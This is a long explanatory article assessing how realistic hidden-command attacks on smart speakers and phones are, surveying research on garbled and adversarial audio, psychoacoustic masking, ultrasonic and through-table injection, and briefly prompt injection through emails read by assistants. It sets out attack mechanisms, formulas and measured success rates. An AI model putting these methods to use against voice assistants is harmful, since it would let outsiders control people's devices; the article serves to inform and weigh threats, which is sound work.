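# Hidden-command attacks on smartphones and smart speakers: how realistic is the threat?

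## What is a hidden command?

A hidden command is an instruction that a phone, smart speaker or other voice-controlled device acts on, but that people nearby do not hear, do not understand or do not notice. Suppose a family is watching a video near an Amazon Echo, a loudspeaker that answers spoken requests. The soundtrack contains a short signal that nobody in the family can pick out from the music. The light on the Echo comes on for a moment and the lamp in the hall goes off, although nobody asked for it.

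*Cocaine Noodles* (Vaidya, Zhang and colleagues, 2015) was among the first papers to describe such an attack, and researchers have since demonstrated most of its steps separately. It is much less clear whether the steps would work together in an ordinary home. Judging that requires knowing what happens between the microphone picking up a sound and the lamp responding.

### From sound to action

When the owner makes an ordinary request, such as "Alexa, turn off the hall light", the microphone turns the pressure changes in the air into a varying voltage. A converter measures that voltage many thousands of times a second and records each measurement as a number. Every later stage works on those numbers. A speaker without a camera has no other information about the room, so it treats any signal that produces the right numbers as a request unless the maker has added a separate check.

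The device discards most of the numbers almost at once. Amazon (2023) describes a short buffer in temporary memory, which the Echo continuously overwrites while a program on the device looks for the wake word, the phrase (here "Alexa") that makes a listening device start to process a command. The name "Alex", or somebody saying "Alexa" on television, can set off this detector by mistake, according to Amazon's *Alexa and Alexa Device FAQs*. Amazon's servers therefore repeat the check with more computing power and end the audio stream if they do not find the wake word too. Apple described a similar arrangement for "Hey Siri", with several stages of analysis on the device and a further one on the server, in a notice quoted in The Loop's *Siri privacy and grading FAQ* (2019). A hidden command meant for an Echo normally has to satisfy both detectors, and the second runs on Amazon's servers, where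 outsiders cannot examine it.

One exception is Follow Up Mode, which Amazon turns on when an owner joins Alexa+, the newest version of Alexa. A compatible device then accepts follow-up requests without a repeated wake word. A hidden command that arrived just after a real conversation with Alexa would not need the wake word, but the attacker would have to time it correctly.

The speech recogniser then turns the recorded sound into text. *Hidden Voice Commands* (Carlini, Mishra and colleagues, 2016) divides this work into four steps. The recogniser first filters out frequencies beyond the range of the human voice and drops stretches that are too quiet. It then cuts the rest into frames of about 20 milliseconds and reduces each frame to a few values that describe its dominant frequencies. Third, a model matches those values to likely words, and the last step ranks the candidate sentences by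 grammar and other clues. Noise that isn't speech can still get through the first step if it has the right loudness and pitch. Some newer systems skip the separate transcript and use an audio-language model that takes sound directly as input, but Amazon still makes a text transcript of each spoken Alexa request. The assistant uses the text to work out what the speaker wants, in this case which lamp to switch and whether to turn it on or off.

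Amazon's servers recognize and interpret the commands given to an Echo. Some owners could once have their commands processed on the device, but Jackson's *Do You Hear What I Hear?* (2025) reported that Amazon withdrew that option on 28 March 2025. Certain models still have a limited offline mode for things like lights and plugs. Google's Assistant also waits to be activated and then sends the request to Google's servers, according to Google's *Data security and privacy on devices that work with Assistant*. With the newer Gemini for Home, most Google speakers do little on the device beyond detecting the wake word, if Comparitech's *A complete guide to smart speaker privacy* is right.

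Apple, by contrast, processes Siri requests on the device whenever possible (Apple, 2025). Apple's February 2026 notice, *Siri, Dictation & Privacy*, says that audio goes to Apple's servers unless the Siri settings show that the device handles speech itself. SlashGear's *How Much Of Your Personal Data Can iOS 27's New Siri Actually See?* explains that the rebuilt Siri in iOS 27 keeps a similar split and sends harder requests to servers that Apple calls Private Cloud Compute.

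The location matters to an attacker because anyone can buy a phone and study the software on it, but an outsider can only see the output of a recogniser in a data centre. The company can also replace that recogniser at any time, so a sound that works now may fail a month later.

Once the assistant has chosen an action, it may check whether the person speaking is allowed to request it, but these checks are patchy. Alexa allows voice purchases by default, though an owner can require a spoken confirmation code or turn voice purchasing off. Alexa can also learn to recognise a household member's voice, but Amazon presents this feature mainly as a way to personalise answers. If no check blocks the action, the cloud service sends the instruction to the lamp and a reply to the Echo. The Echo plays the reply aloud, which gives the owner the best chance of noticing the command.

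### Four ways to hide an instruction

An attacker can make a command that people hear but do not understand. The listener hears a hiss or a garbled electronic noise, which the speech recogniser transcribes as a sentence. Vaidya and colleagues worked on this kind of command. They expected people to disregard it because almost everyone ignores the odd electronic sounds that occur now and then even in quiet offices.

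An attacker can also disguise the command in carrier audio, the ordinary speech, music or noise in which it is placed, as in the living-room video. The usual tool is adversarial audio, sound altered by calculation so that a machine interprets it as something other than what people hear. Vice describes such an attack on DeepSpeech, a neural-network speech recogniser, which transcribed a different sentence from an altered recording that was 99.9 per cent similar to the original. The attacker's program tries many small alterations and keeps those that bring the transcript closer to the sentence the attacker wants.

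In inaudible injection, the command travels on a signal people can't hear, such as ultrasound or modulated light. Some microphones distort ultrasound into an audible-band signal inside the device, and the recogniser then receives something that looks like a voice. Vaidya and colleagues ruled out silent commands because recognisers filter out frequencies outside the range of speech, but the distortion happens before that filter. By 2015, as they discuss, two French researchers had already put commands into smartphones by sending radio signals to plugged-in headphones from about two metres away.

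The last kind, prompt injection, involves no sound, so the microphone, wake word and speech recogniser play no part. Alexa+ accepts emails and documents from its users and can turn their contents into reminders and calendar entries. Apple's new Siri searches messages and emails and can operate apps on the owner's behalf, according to MacRumors' *Siri AI in iOS 27*. Other people write many of those emails, and prompt injection occurs when one contains an instruction that the assistant obeys as if the user had given it.

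A command that anyone in the room could hear is not hidden, even if someone plays it while the owner is out. Shouting "Alexa, turn off the hall light" through an open window may well work if the house is empty, but anyone at home would recognise the command and could cancel it. Some attacks are borderline. *Alexa versus Alexa* (2022) concerns smart speakers that issue voice commands to themselves, and whether such a command goes unnoticed depends on who is in the room. The audible attack is a useful baseline because it needs no laboratory. Hiding a command takes considerable effort, which is worthwhile only when someone is likely to be there to hear it.

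Hidden commands are also a small part of what can go wrong with a voice assistant. *A Survey on Amazon Alexa Attack Surfaces* (Li, Kim and Sy, 2021) identifies six points where Alexa can be attacked, from capturing a voice to storing it in the cloud. *Security and Privacy Problems in Voice Assistant Applications* (2023) covers malicious skills, which are add-on programs from outside developers that create a security problem for an owner who installs them, even without any hidden sound.

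### What a threat model states

Any claim that an attack works depends on a threat model, which states what the attacker wants, knows and can do, and what the victim is doing at the time. In Vaidya and colleagues' model, the attacker wants a device to carry out unauthorised commands, knows little about the speech recogniser, and can play a sound that reaches the microphone at about 70 decibels, roughly the level of a loud conversation. The device accepts commands in any voice. The owner may hear the noise but is not using the device, and so may miss what appears on its screen.

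The attack depends heavily on those last assumptions. An owner holding the phone can see the command appear. Carlini and colleagues noted that by 2016 Google and Apple already offered voice match, a check that a command sounds like an enrolled user, but doubted that it would necessarily stop an attacker who had recordings of the owner.

A white-box attacker knows the internals of the model under attack. For example, someone who downloads CMU Sphinx, an open-source speech recogniser, can calculate from its parameters which sounds will produce which words. A black-box attacker sees only the outputs, as would anyone outside Amazon attacking the recogniser behind an Echo. Vaidya and colleagues sent distorted recordings to Google's recogniser through a public interface, read the transcriptions, and adjusted the distortion until the recogniser transcribed speech that people mostly did not understand.

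An attack works over the air if a loudspeaker plays the sound and a microphone picks it up. Many experiments instead feed a sound file directly to the software, which is far easier. Carlini and colleagues made files that Sphinx transcribed correctly when it received them directly, but it failed on them through a loudspeaker until the researchers tuned the sound to their equipment. Hackaday (2018) reports an informal trial in which a command disguised in speech was played to a Google Pixel phone in a noisy place. The phone recognized only the phrase that people could hear.

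An attack transfers if it was made for one model but also works on another, for instance if a noise calculated for Sphinx also works on an Echo. *Practical Hidden Voice Attacks against Speech and Speaker Recognition Systems* (Abdullah, Garcia and colleagues, 2019) points out that hidden-command attacks often depend heavily on white-box knowledge of one particular model. Attacks that depend on such knowledge are unlikely to transfer well.

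We can therefore learn little about the risk to the family on the sofa from a white-box attack tested with a sound file. The attacker who made that video has to attack a black-box system over the air, through a television in a room they have never seen.

### Where the question came from

The title of the 2015 paper refers to a known error in Google Now, the Android phone assistant of the time, which often mistook the spoken words "cocaine noodles" for its wake phrase, "OK Google". Vaidya and colleagues, at Georgetown University, asked whether there are sounds that machines interpret as speech but people hear as noise. They imagined a passenger in a lift whose phone responds to a strange noise from the ceiling by texting a number that charges a fee. They also imagined attacks through radio, television and viral videos that would reach millions of devices. In their experiment, they tested only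 one phone, a Samsung Galaxy S4, on a table about 30 centimetres from a pair of loudspeakers in a large and fairly quiet room.

In 2016, Carlini and colleagues, a larger team from Georgetown and the University of California, Berkeley, moved the loudspeakers to about three metres from the phones and added recorded background noise. They showed separately that white-box attackers could make commands that almost no listener understood. They expected attackers to keep some advantage for as long as people and machines process speech differently.

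That claim about what is possible may well be right. But both teams used rooms and devices under their own control, and they measured human understanding by paying online workers to transcribe the recordings. The workers could replay each recording as often as they liked, which made their task easier than a real victim's, but the test cannot show whether an owner at home would look up at a strange noise or notice the phone lighting up afterwards. The two papers established that devices will act on sounds that people cannot make out, but left open whether this matters outside a laboratory.

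An attack must meet four conditions to matter. The attacker needs a way to get sound to the microphone or text to the assistant. The signal must survive the trip through the air and get past the wake-word detector and the recogniser. The assistant must have permission to act, and it may let anyone control a lamp but not make a purchase. Finally, nobody must interrupt the attack.

Meeting one condition can make another harder to meet. A popular video can reach a vast number of living rooms, but its creator cannot know the volume, the distance or the model of speaker in any of them. An attacker who controls a lift's loudspeaker can measure the space and rehearse, but reaches only the people who ride in that lift.

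Interruption is the hardest of the four to predict because it depends on people. An Echo lights up or makes a sound whenever it detects its wake word, and most assistants answer aloud. Vaidya and colleagues suggested that an attacker could mask the answer with noise. Carlini and colleagues found it nearly impossible to cancel a device's beep with an opposing sound, even in a model that made the task unrealistically easy. But they thought owners would soon get used to the beep and ignore it.

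## How can people fail to recognise a command they hear?

A person and a speech recogniser can use different parts of the same sound. The recogniser reduces the sound to a few numbers and discards the rest, including detail that people need to follow speech. An attacker can spoil that detail while leaving the numbers almost unchanged. People in the room can hear the result, unlike a command sent by ultrasound, but they mistake it for noise or a song that sounds slightly off.

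Researchers worked out most of this between 2015 and 2019, using the speech recognisers of those years. We can't use their success rates to estimate how often a current Echo or iPhone would respond, but their studies show how the attack works and what an attacker has to give up to make it work across a room.

### What a recogniser discards

Sphinx, the open-source recogniser that Carlini and colleagues attacked in 2016, processes sound in overlapping frames of 410 measurements. It summarises each frame in 13 numbers and then calculates how quickly those numbers change between frames. A vast number of different frames give the same 13 numbers, and the later stages of the recogniser treat them identically. A frame from a clearly spoken vowel may give the same numbers as one that sounds like a buzz.

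Part of the loss occurs when a recogniser splits a frame into its component frequencies. Each frequency has a strength and a phase, which is the point in its cycle where the wave begins. Abdullah and colleagues explain that recognisers commonly keep the strengths and drop the phases, so waves of quite different shapes can yield the same features. People tend to hear a wave with abrupt breaks as noise, even if its frequencies are those of speech. Most speech lies below about 8,000 hertz, and recognisers also filter out higher frequencies that people can hear. A loud tone above that point can therefore distract or even hurt a listener without reaching the model.

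Recognisers can also work with shorter speech sounds than people can. In ordinary speech a single sound may take up a dozen frames. Sphinx can recognise a sound from three or four, but people find speech that short very hard to follow.

### Commands that sound like noise

Carlini and colleagues' black-box attack uses the same trial-and-error method as Vaidya and colleagues' earlier one. A program converts an ordinary recording of the command into features and then back into sound, adding some noise. The conversion removes much of what the features do not capture. The attacker adjusts the distortion until the recogniser gets the words right but a person does not.

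The researchers tested three phrases on a Samsung Galaxy S4 and an iPhone 6, both running Google's recogniser, with recorded background noise from places such as a casino and a classroom. Each figure for the phones is based on 40 attempts. To test human understanding, online workers transcribed the phrases, and four of the researchers judged whether each transcription had the right meaning. No worker heard both versions of the same phrase.

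| Phrase | Phones, normal | Phones, garbled | People, normal | People, garbled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "OK Google" | 90% | 95% | 89% | 22% |
| "Turn on airplane mode" | 75% | 45% | 69% | 24% |
| "Call 911" | 90% | 40% | 87% | 94% |

The wake phrase gave by far the best result. This may overstate how well the attack works, because makers tune their recognisers to detect their own wake words. Abdullah and colleagues left such phrases out of their later tests for this reason. In a real attack, the phone must also recognise the command that follows. If the two steps were independent, the phones would have accepted a garbled "OK Google, turn on airplane mode" about 43 per cent of the time.

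After listening to their garbled version of "Call 911", the researchers believed nobody would understand it, but people understood it slightly more often than the normal version. The researchers already knew the words, which makes it hard to judge how a recording sounds to someone who doesn't. They also suspected that Americans recognise the phrase easily because they know it so well.

The commands reached the phones at about 88 decibels, roughly 32 times the power of the background noise, which was about 73 decibels. Anyone in the room would have heard the commands, whether or not they understood the words.

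The white-box attack on Sphinx hid the words far better. The attackers knew the model's parameters, so their program could work backwards from the phrase to a sequence of speech sounds instead of starting from a recording. It then built frames to match each sound, using as few as Sphinx would accept. The attackers made three commands, to take a picture, send a text and open a malicious website. Online workers produced 377 transcriptions of these commands, and one had the right meaning. The workers got 74 per cent of naturally spoken phrases right.

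To make a command work over the air, the program had to play each attempt through the loudspeaker, record it and correct the errors, which took 32 hours for "okay google, take a picture". Sphinx then recognised the finished file in 82 of 100 plays, from half a metre away and with almost no background noise. The file was suited to that particular loudspeaker, and Sphinx was already an old design that neural networks were replacing.

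### Hiding a command inside other audio

A hiss from nowhere may make people curious. A command buried in a song gives them something else to listen to, and this is what adversarial audio tries to achieve. Let *x* be the original recording, *d* the change that the attacker adds, *t* the phrase the attacker wants, and *f* the recogniser. The attacker looks for the quietest change that produces the phrase:

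minimise size(*d*), subject to *f*(*x* + *d*) = *t*

A computer cannot solve this directly, because a transcript is simply right or wrong and gives no hint whether a tiny adjustment helped. Attackers therefore replace the condition with a penalty *L*, which shrinks as the recogniser gives the phrase *t* a higher probability:

minimise size(*d*) + *c* × *L*(*x* + *d*, *t*)

The constant *c* sets how much the transcript matters to the attacker compared with the loudness. A white-box attacker can calculate how each number in *d* affects the total, shift them all slightly in the helpful direction, and repeat this hundreds or thousands of times.

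Researchers often report the loudness of the change as a signal-to-noise ratio, with the original recording as the signal and the change as the noise. If P(*x*) is the average power of the recording and P(*d*) that of the change, the ratio in decibels is 10 × log₁₀(P(*x*) / P(*d*)). At 30 decibels the recording has 1,000 times the power of the change, at 10 decibels it has 10 times the power, and at 0 decibels the two are equally powerful.

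Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Audio Adversarial Examples*, applied this method to DeepSpeech, the neural-network recogniser in the demonstration that Vice described. They took 100 speech recordings and chose ten wrong phrases for each. DeepSpeech produced exactly the chosen phrase every time. On average, the peak of the change was 31 decibels below the recording's peak, or about one thirty-fifth as high. This figure compares peaks rather than average power, so it is not a signal-to-noise ratio in the sense above. Hiding a phrase in classical music took a stronger change, with a peak about a tenth as high as the music's.

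Every sound went to DeepSpeech as a file, and none of them worked through a loudspeaker. Random noise too weak to upset the transcription of ordinary speech was enough to break the attack. This is to be expected from the formula, because the program makes *d* as small as it can for one exact set of numbers, and a loudspeaker, a room and a microphone change all of those numbers.

### Getting the sound across a room

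In *CommanderSong*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2018) hid 12 commands, including "Echo, open the front door", in 26 songs. They targeted Kaldi, an open-source speech recogniser popular with researchers. When they supplied the songs as audio files, Kaldi transcribed every word of the commands. The signal-to-noise ratios were between 14 and 18.6 decibels, meaning that the changes to a song had at most 4 per cent of its power.

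The researchers added random noise during the calculation so that the commands would still work when played through different loudspeakers. They knew of no commercial device that used Kaldi, so they played two of the commands from 1.5 metres away in a meeting room, recorded them on an iPhone 6S and passed the recordings to Kaldi. The success rate ran from 60 to 96 per cent, depending on the loudspeaker. They measured success by correctly transcribed words, so a rate of 90 per cent does not mean that nine in ten commands would have worked.

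In these versions, the signal-to-noise ratio fell below 2 decibels, which means that the added sound had around 70 per cent as much power as the song. Yuan and colleagues describe the change as "slightly bigger", which understates it.

Yakura and Sakuma, working in Japan, got better results from a similar idea in *Robust Audio Adversarial Example for a Physical Attack* (2018). Their calculation included background noise and the echoes of many real rooms, using 615 published measurements. They hid three short phrases in four-second clips of a Bach cello suite and a pop song. DeepSpeech recognised all six combinations in ten plays out of ten, both from half a metre away and when the clips were broadcast by radio. Hiding "open the door" in the pop song needed a change with under 5 per cent of the music's power, but hiding "OK Google" in the Bach needed one about as powerful as the cello.

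Those perfect scores came from extensive selection. For each combination, the researchers played 500 intermediate versions ten times each, which took more than 18 hours in a quiet room, and reported the quietest version that never failed. Luck probably contributed a little to some of the scores. An attacker could select versions in the same way, but only with equipment and a room like the victim's.

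### Putting the change where the ear misses it

The size of *d* is a crude guide to what people hear. A loud tone makes quieter sounds at nearby frequencies inaudible, an effect known as masking. MP3 files are small partly because the format discards sounds that listeners wouldn't hear. An attacker can also use this effect, by putting the change where the original recording will mask it.

*Adversarial Attacks Against Automatic Speech Recognition Systems via Psychoacoustic Hiding* (Schönherr, Kohls and colleagues, 2018) describes a way to hide a command in a recording. The researchers calculated the threshold of hearing for every moment and frequency, then steered their changes towards the places where they would stay below it. In one example, people heard a sentence about the cost of a Disney project, while the speech recogniser Kaldi transcribed an announcement by a space invader. The attack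 succeeded in up to 98 per cent of cases, and a ten-second clip took less than two minutes to prepare. The researchers assumed perfect transmission and supplied every sound as a file.

Applying the hearing thresholds made the attack harder. After 500 rounds of adjustment without them, Kaldi got about 2 per cent of the target words wrong. With them, the error rate was 36 per cent, even though the researchers let the change exceed the thresholds by up to 20 decibels. Extra rounds and a careful choice of recording and phrase brought the success rate back up. The change did not always stay below the threshold of hearing, but listeners clearly preferred the versions that took masking into account.

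The results also show why the signal-to-noise ratio can be an unreliable measure of how audible a change is. The strictest versions had a worse ratio than those with 20 decibels of leeway, yet listeners rated them at least as highly. A somewhat stronger change can be harder to hear if it is in the right part of the sound.

No one combined masking with resistance to echoes until the following year. Qin, Carlini and colleagues (2019), in *Imperceptible, Robust, and Targeted Adversarial Examples for Automatic Speech Recognition*, attacked Lingvo, a Google recogniser, with recordings from audiobooks. Lingvo transcribed all 1,000 masked files as the sentences they had chosen. When they put a sample of such files through a program that imitates the echoes of different rooms, the success rate fell from 100 per cent to zero.

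To overcome echoes, Qin and colleagues optimised the change across 1,000 simulated rooms and tested it in 100 others. When they also used masking, about half of the attacks succeeded. The tests used no loudspeaker or microphone, and Qin and colleagues say that their sounds do not yet work fully over the air. As they expected, a stronger change works in more rooms but is easier for people to hear.

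### A cheaper attack, and a louder one

Abdullah and colleagues heavily distorted ordinary recordings in ways that the usual feature extraction ignores. They broke up the shape of the wave, altered its phases, added high tones and speeded up the speech. Producing each sound took a fraction of a second and required no knowledge of the model. They tested 12 systems, seven of them commercial services, and produced some 20,000 distorted recordings that the systems still processed correctly. Two of the systems identified speakers, and these accepted the distorted sounds as the original speaker's voice.

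The researchers played a selection of the sounds through a loudspeaker, recorded them with a microphone one foot away, and sent the recordings to seven recognisers as files. DeepSpeech transcribed all 15 of its sounds. The other six recognisers together transcribed 20 out of 24, counting the milder versions that the researchers substituted after Kaldi failed on all of its first four.

This attack is the most practical of the group because it needs neither the model's parameters nor hours of preparation. It is also the most conspicuous. Abdullah and colleagues chose the recordings that sounded worst and note that the high tones may be painful. They assume the victim will hear the noise but not understand it.

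The researchers ran no listening test, so it is uncertain whether people would fail to understand the command. They argue that online tests leave too much to chance, including the listener's age, first language, hearing, equipment and surroundings, and that general findings about hearing are a better guide than a small survey. That criticism of online tests is fair, but general findings cannot establish whether a particular recording of "open the door" is unintelligible. Carlini and colleagues' mistake over "call 911" also shows how badly experts can misjudge their own sounds. I would trust an imperfect test with strangers more than the attacker's own judgement.

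### Testing the word "imperceptible"

People may hear a hidden command as noise without words, notice nothing odd, or be unable to tell the altered recording from the original even when they compare the two. The listening studies asked different questions, so their results are only roughly comparable. The questions were most alike in three of the studies, which asked online listeners whether anything sounded noisy or abnormal.

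| Study | Version | Heard something wrong, altered | Heard something wrong, original |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yuan and colleagues | Song files | 15–28%, by type of music | Not played |
| Yuan and colleagues | Songs for playback over the air | 65% | Not played |
| Yakura and Sakuma | Music for playback over the air | 32–56%, by clip | Not played |
| Qin and colleagues | Masked speech files | 23% | 19% |
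| Qin and colleagues | Masked speech for simulated rooms | 83% | 6% |

Only the masked files come close to being imperceptible, and they failed in every simulated room. When Qin and colleagues strengthened the sound to survive echoes, most of their listeners noticed something. The two music studies are harder to interpret because their listeners heard only altered clips. Some people report noise even in a clean recording, as 19 per cent did in Qin and colleagues' first test, so part of the 65 per cent may have nothing to do with the attack.

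What listeners report depends as much on the wording of the task as on the sound. When Qin and colleagues told listeners that one of two recordings was a modified copy, 66 per cent picked out the original, against 50 per cent for guessing. The other recordings in a test also affect the answers. The share of people who heard noise in clean speech dropped from 19 to 6 per cent when the other recordings were obviously noisy, probably because the clean ones sounded better by contrast.

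People can notice that a recording sounds wrong without recognising that it contains a command. None of Yuan and colleagues' 204 listeners identified any hidden words, and about 40 per cent attributed the noise in the over-the-air versions to the loudspeaker or a radio. One of Yakura and Sakuma's listeners compared a clip to a bad Skype call. Even after the researchers told listeners that the clips contained a voice and gave them eight possible phrases, at most two of the 25 listeners for any clip chose the right one.

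Schönherr and colleagues ran the most controlled test, with headphones in a soundproofed room. Their 22 listeners made errors in 12.6 per cent of the words whether or not the recording contained a hidden command, and nobody transcribed the command. In a separate test, people who compared the recordings directly usually rated the original higher, but an owner at home has no original for comparison.

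Music helps an attacker mainly by giving people an innocent explanation for what they hear. It does not have to be loud. Yuan and colleagues' listeners noticed problems least often in soft music and most often in rock, and Schönherr and colleagues got some of their best ratings with birdsong. Background noise in the room is less useful because it also masks the command from the device. In Carlini and colleagues' tests, the phones stopped detecting speech when the command was less than 5 decibels above the background.

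Attention probably makes the largest difference, but the tests cover it least well, since none of these teams tested people who were busy with something else. Carlini and colleagues placed a garbled command between two spoken sentences and asked people to transcribe the recording. Only 24 per cent tried to transcribe the command, even though participants were being paid to listen. Somebody absorbed in a film would presumably try even less hard. But an owner who says "Alexa" ten times a day may recognise that word in a noise that means nothing to a stranger, much as the American workers recognised "call 911".

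## How can a command reach a microphone without being heard?

Somebody may still notice the sound of garbled speech or an altered song. Inaudible injection avoids this by sending the command as light or as ultrasound, which is sound above the upper limit of human hearing, about 20,000 hertz. Ultrasonic attacks rely on distortion in the microphone itself.

### How ultrasound turns into a voice

An ideal microphone produces a voltage in exact proportion to the pressure of the sound. A real one adds a little of the pressure squared. Roy, Shen and colleagues (2018), in *Inaudible Voice Commands*, use a simple model of this, in which *s* is the arriving sound and k1 and k2 are fixed numbers for a given microphone:

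output = k1·*s* + k2·*s*²

The first term is the ordinary recording, and the second is distortion, known as microphone nonlinearity. This distortion is negligible for speech because k2 is small and the parts behave almost ideally at audible frequencies. It becomes noticeable when the sound is both ultrasonic and strong.

When two tones arrive together, the squared term contains a new tone at the difference between their frequencies. In Roy and colleagues' example, tones at 38,000 and 40,000 hertz produce one at 2,000 hertz. Nobody in the room can hear this new tone, because it exists only as a voltage inside the device.

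To send speech, an attacker plays a steady ultrasonic tone of frequency *f* and makes its loudness follow the voice signal *v*. AM radio stations do the same with radio waves. Engineers call the steady tone a carrier wave, which has nothing to do with carrier audio such as a song. The sound in the air is

*s* = (1 + *v*) · cos(2π*ft*)

Before the device converts the voltage into numbers, a filter removes frequencies above the audible range. It removes the whole of k1·*s*, which contains only frequencies close to *f*. The squared term is

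*s*² = (1 + *v*)² · cos²(2π*ft*)

Since cos²(*x*) = ½ + ½cos(2*x*), this is the same as

*s*² = ½(1 + *v*)² + ½(1 + *v*)² · cos(4π*ft*)

The second part lies around twice the carrier frequency, so the filter removes it too. Multiplying out the first part leaves

k2 · (½ + *v* + ½*v*²)

The ½ term is a constant voltage and makes no sound. The *v* term is the attacker's voice signal, now at its original audible frequencies, and the ½*v*² term is distortion.

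Suppose the carrier is at 25,000 hertz and the "voice" is a single tone at 400 hertz that varies the loudness as far as it will go, so *v* = cos(2π·400*t*). The air then contains three tones, at 24,600, 25,000 and 25,400 hertz, all of them inaudible. Putting *v* into the last formula gives

k2 · (¾ + cos(2π·400*t*) + ¼·cos(2π·800*t*))

The device records the 400 hertz tone and a distortion at 800 hertz that is a quarter as strong. Halving the variation in loudness would reduce the distortion to an eighth of the 400 hertz tone, but it would also make that tone half as strong.

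In *DolphinAttack*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2017) sent a 400 hertz tone to a Nexus 7 tablet in this way and found distortion at 800 hertz, 1,200 hertz and higher frequencies. The squared term alone cannot produce the 1,200 hertz tone, and they suspected that it came from the rest of the tablet's audio circuits. At some carrier frequencies, the distortion was stronger than the wanted tone, and recognition failed. The carrier frequencies that worked differed widely between devices.

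Speech contains many tones at once, so Zhang and colleagues also compared recordings of the word "Hey". Speech recognisers can usually cope with scores under 8 on a common distortion scale. An ordinary recording through a loudspeaker scored 3.1, and the ultrasonic version scored 7.6, just under that limit.

The strength of the recovered voice also depends on the square of the carrier's strength. If the ultrasound is half as strong when it reaches the microphone, the recovered voice is a quarter as strong. Sound pressure from a small source roughly halves each time the distance doubles, so an attacker who moves twice as far away loses about three quarters of the recovered voice's strength, even without counting absorption by the air.

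### The first tests on real devices

Zhang and colleagues, at Zhejiang University, tried the attack on 16 models of phone, tablet, computer, watch, smart speaker and car. Their main equipment was a laboratory signal generator, an amplifier and a high-quality ultrasonic loudspeaker. Commands got through on 15 models. On the iPhone 6 Plus, they could wake Siri from 2 centimetres away but could not give it an instruction.

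The maximum range for a correctly transcribed command was 1.75 metres on an iPhone 4s and 1.65 metres on an Amazon Echo. It was 18 centimetres on an iPhone 7 Plus and 6 centimetres on a Nexus 5X. These are best-case figures, because the researchers pointed the device's most susceptible microphone at the loudspeaker, in an office with moderate background noise, and woke the assistant by hand before testing commands.

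The ultrasound was inaudible but extremely intense, measuring 125 decibels at 10 centimetres from the loudspeaker. An Apple Watch recognised every attempt at "Call 1234567890" once the level passed about 106 decibels, and a Samsung Galaxy S6 Edge needed about 114. Audible noise also interfered with recognition. With recorded street noise playing, the watch still responded to "Hey Siri" in 90 per cent of attempts but recognised "Turn on airplane mode" in only 30 per cent.

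At the time, Siri also checked for its owner's voice before waking. Zhang and colleagues trained it on one synthetic voice and tried 89 others, of which 35 woke it. The check blocked more than half of them, but an attacker could try several voices.

A signal generator is hard to carry past a victim unnoticed, so the researchers also built a portable version around a Galaxy S6 Edge. The phone's loudspeaker could control an Apple Watch from 2 centimetres, but it made a noise like crickets at the lower carrier frequencies. Adding an amplifier, a small ultrasonic transmitter and a battery, which together cost under $3, extended the range to 27 centimetres. That range might be enough on a packed train, but it would hardly be enough in a living room.

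### Why more power makes the attack audible

The obvious way to extend a short range is to strengthen the signal. *Inaudible Voice Commands* (2017), which shares its main title with Roy and colleagues' paper, reports a success rate of 100 per cent on an Android phone at 3 metres and 80 per cent on an Echo at 2 metres. Roy and colleagues note that a similar attack published around the same time reached about 3 metres only by becoming partly audible.

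Loudspeakers have the same flaw as microphones. A loudspeaker's amplifier and moving parts add a component proportional to the square of the input signal, so at high power it emits a faint audible copy of the command along with the ultrasound. In a test by Roy and colleagues, five volunteers walked around the researchers' building and marked where they could hear this leak from a single loudspeaker.

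Roy and colleagues avoided this by dividing the signal among 61 small ultrasonic loudspeakers. Suppose one loudspeaker plays only the steady tone, cos(2π*ft*), and another plays only *v*·cos(2π*ft*). When each distorts its own signal, the first leaks a constant, which is silent, and the second leaks ½*v*², so neither leaks *v*, the command itself. The two signals add up to the original *s* at the microphone, whose own distortion then produces *v*.

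The leaked *v*² is still audible at high power, so the researchers cut the voice signal into narrow frequency bands and played them through different loudspeakers. By their analysis, the leak from a narrow band is weaker and falls mostly below 50 hertz, where human hearing is poor. They chose the cuts to keep the total leak under the threshold of hearing at every frequency. The total leak was 5 to 10 decibels below that threshold, whereas the leak from the undivided signal was almost 5 decibels above it.

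At 6 watts, the array woke devices in half of the attempts at an average distance of 7.3 metres. The maximum distance was 8.2 metres for Siri on an iPhone 5S and 9.1 metres for Samsung's assistant on a Galaxy S6. Complete commands had a slightly shorter range because the recogniser had to get every word right.

Roy and colleagues envisaged an attacker who parks in the street and controls the speakers in nearby homes. Their array worked from outside a house with the windows open, but failed when the doors and windows were closed. They thought more power might overcome this, but did not test it. The array is also conspicuous and needs a clear path to its target. Portable equipment still has a much shorter range, up to 3 metres according to *A Portable and Stealthy Inaudible Voice Attack Based on Acoustic Metamaterials* (2025). The paper's introduction notes that a vigilant person can easily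 spot an attacker at that distance.

### Through the table

Ultrasound also travels through solids, so an attacker can hide the source under the surface a phone is lying on. In *SurfingAttack*, Yan, Liu and colleagues (2020) glued a disc 22 millimetres wide to the underside of a tabletop. The disc costs about $5 and vibrates when it receives an electrical signal. The vibration spreads through the tabletop in all directions and enters the phone through its case, where the microphone distorts it just as it distorts ultrasound from the air. When the researchers blocked a phone's microphone opening with cotton and tape, an attack through the air failed but an attack through the table still worked.

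The researchers attacked 17 phones from 30 centimetres away, on plates of glass and steel, and succeeded with 15. The attack failed on a Huawei Mate 9 and a Samsung Galaxy Note 10+, both of which have curved backs. To check whether software was responsible, the researchers installed the same version of Android on the Samsung and on a phone they had attacked successfully. The attack still failed on the Samsung, so they attributed the failures to the shape and materials of the phones' bodies.

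The commands travelled farthest along a strip of aluminium 15 centimetres wide and 9.1 metres long, the longest the researchers could buy. A Google Pixel at the far end accepted every command. Noise in the room made little difference. Even in the loudest setting, which imitated a restaurant or an airport, the Pixel woke every time, and it followed "Read my message" in 80 per cent of attempts.

Wood is less favourable. On a sheet of medium-density fibreboard, two phones accepted commands from at most 42 and 47 centimetres, and a third responded only to the wake word. A plastic sheet stopped the attack completely. Part of the explanation is the mismatch between the table and the phone. The share of the vibration's energy that passes from one material to the other is

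*T* = 4·*Z*₁·*Z*₂ / (*Z*₁ + *Z*₂)²

where *Z*₁ and *Z*₂ are the acoustic impedances of the table and the phone, which depend on the density of each material and the speed of sound in it. If the two are equal, *T* is 1 and everything passes. By Yan and colleagues' estimate, a phone with a glass body receives 97 to 99 per cent of the energy from an aluminium table, but only 31 to 46 per cent from fibreboard.

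Their fibreboard was also 5 millimetres thick, much thinner than most desks. They calculated that the vibration falls by 14 decibels, to about a fifth, when the thickness rises from 3 millimetres to 2 centimetres. The recovered voice varies with the square of the vibration, so it would drop to about a twenty-fifth. A tablecloth also helps protect the phone, one of the researchers told SciTechDaily.

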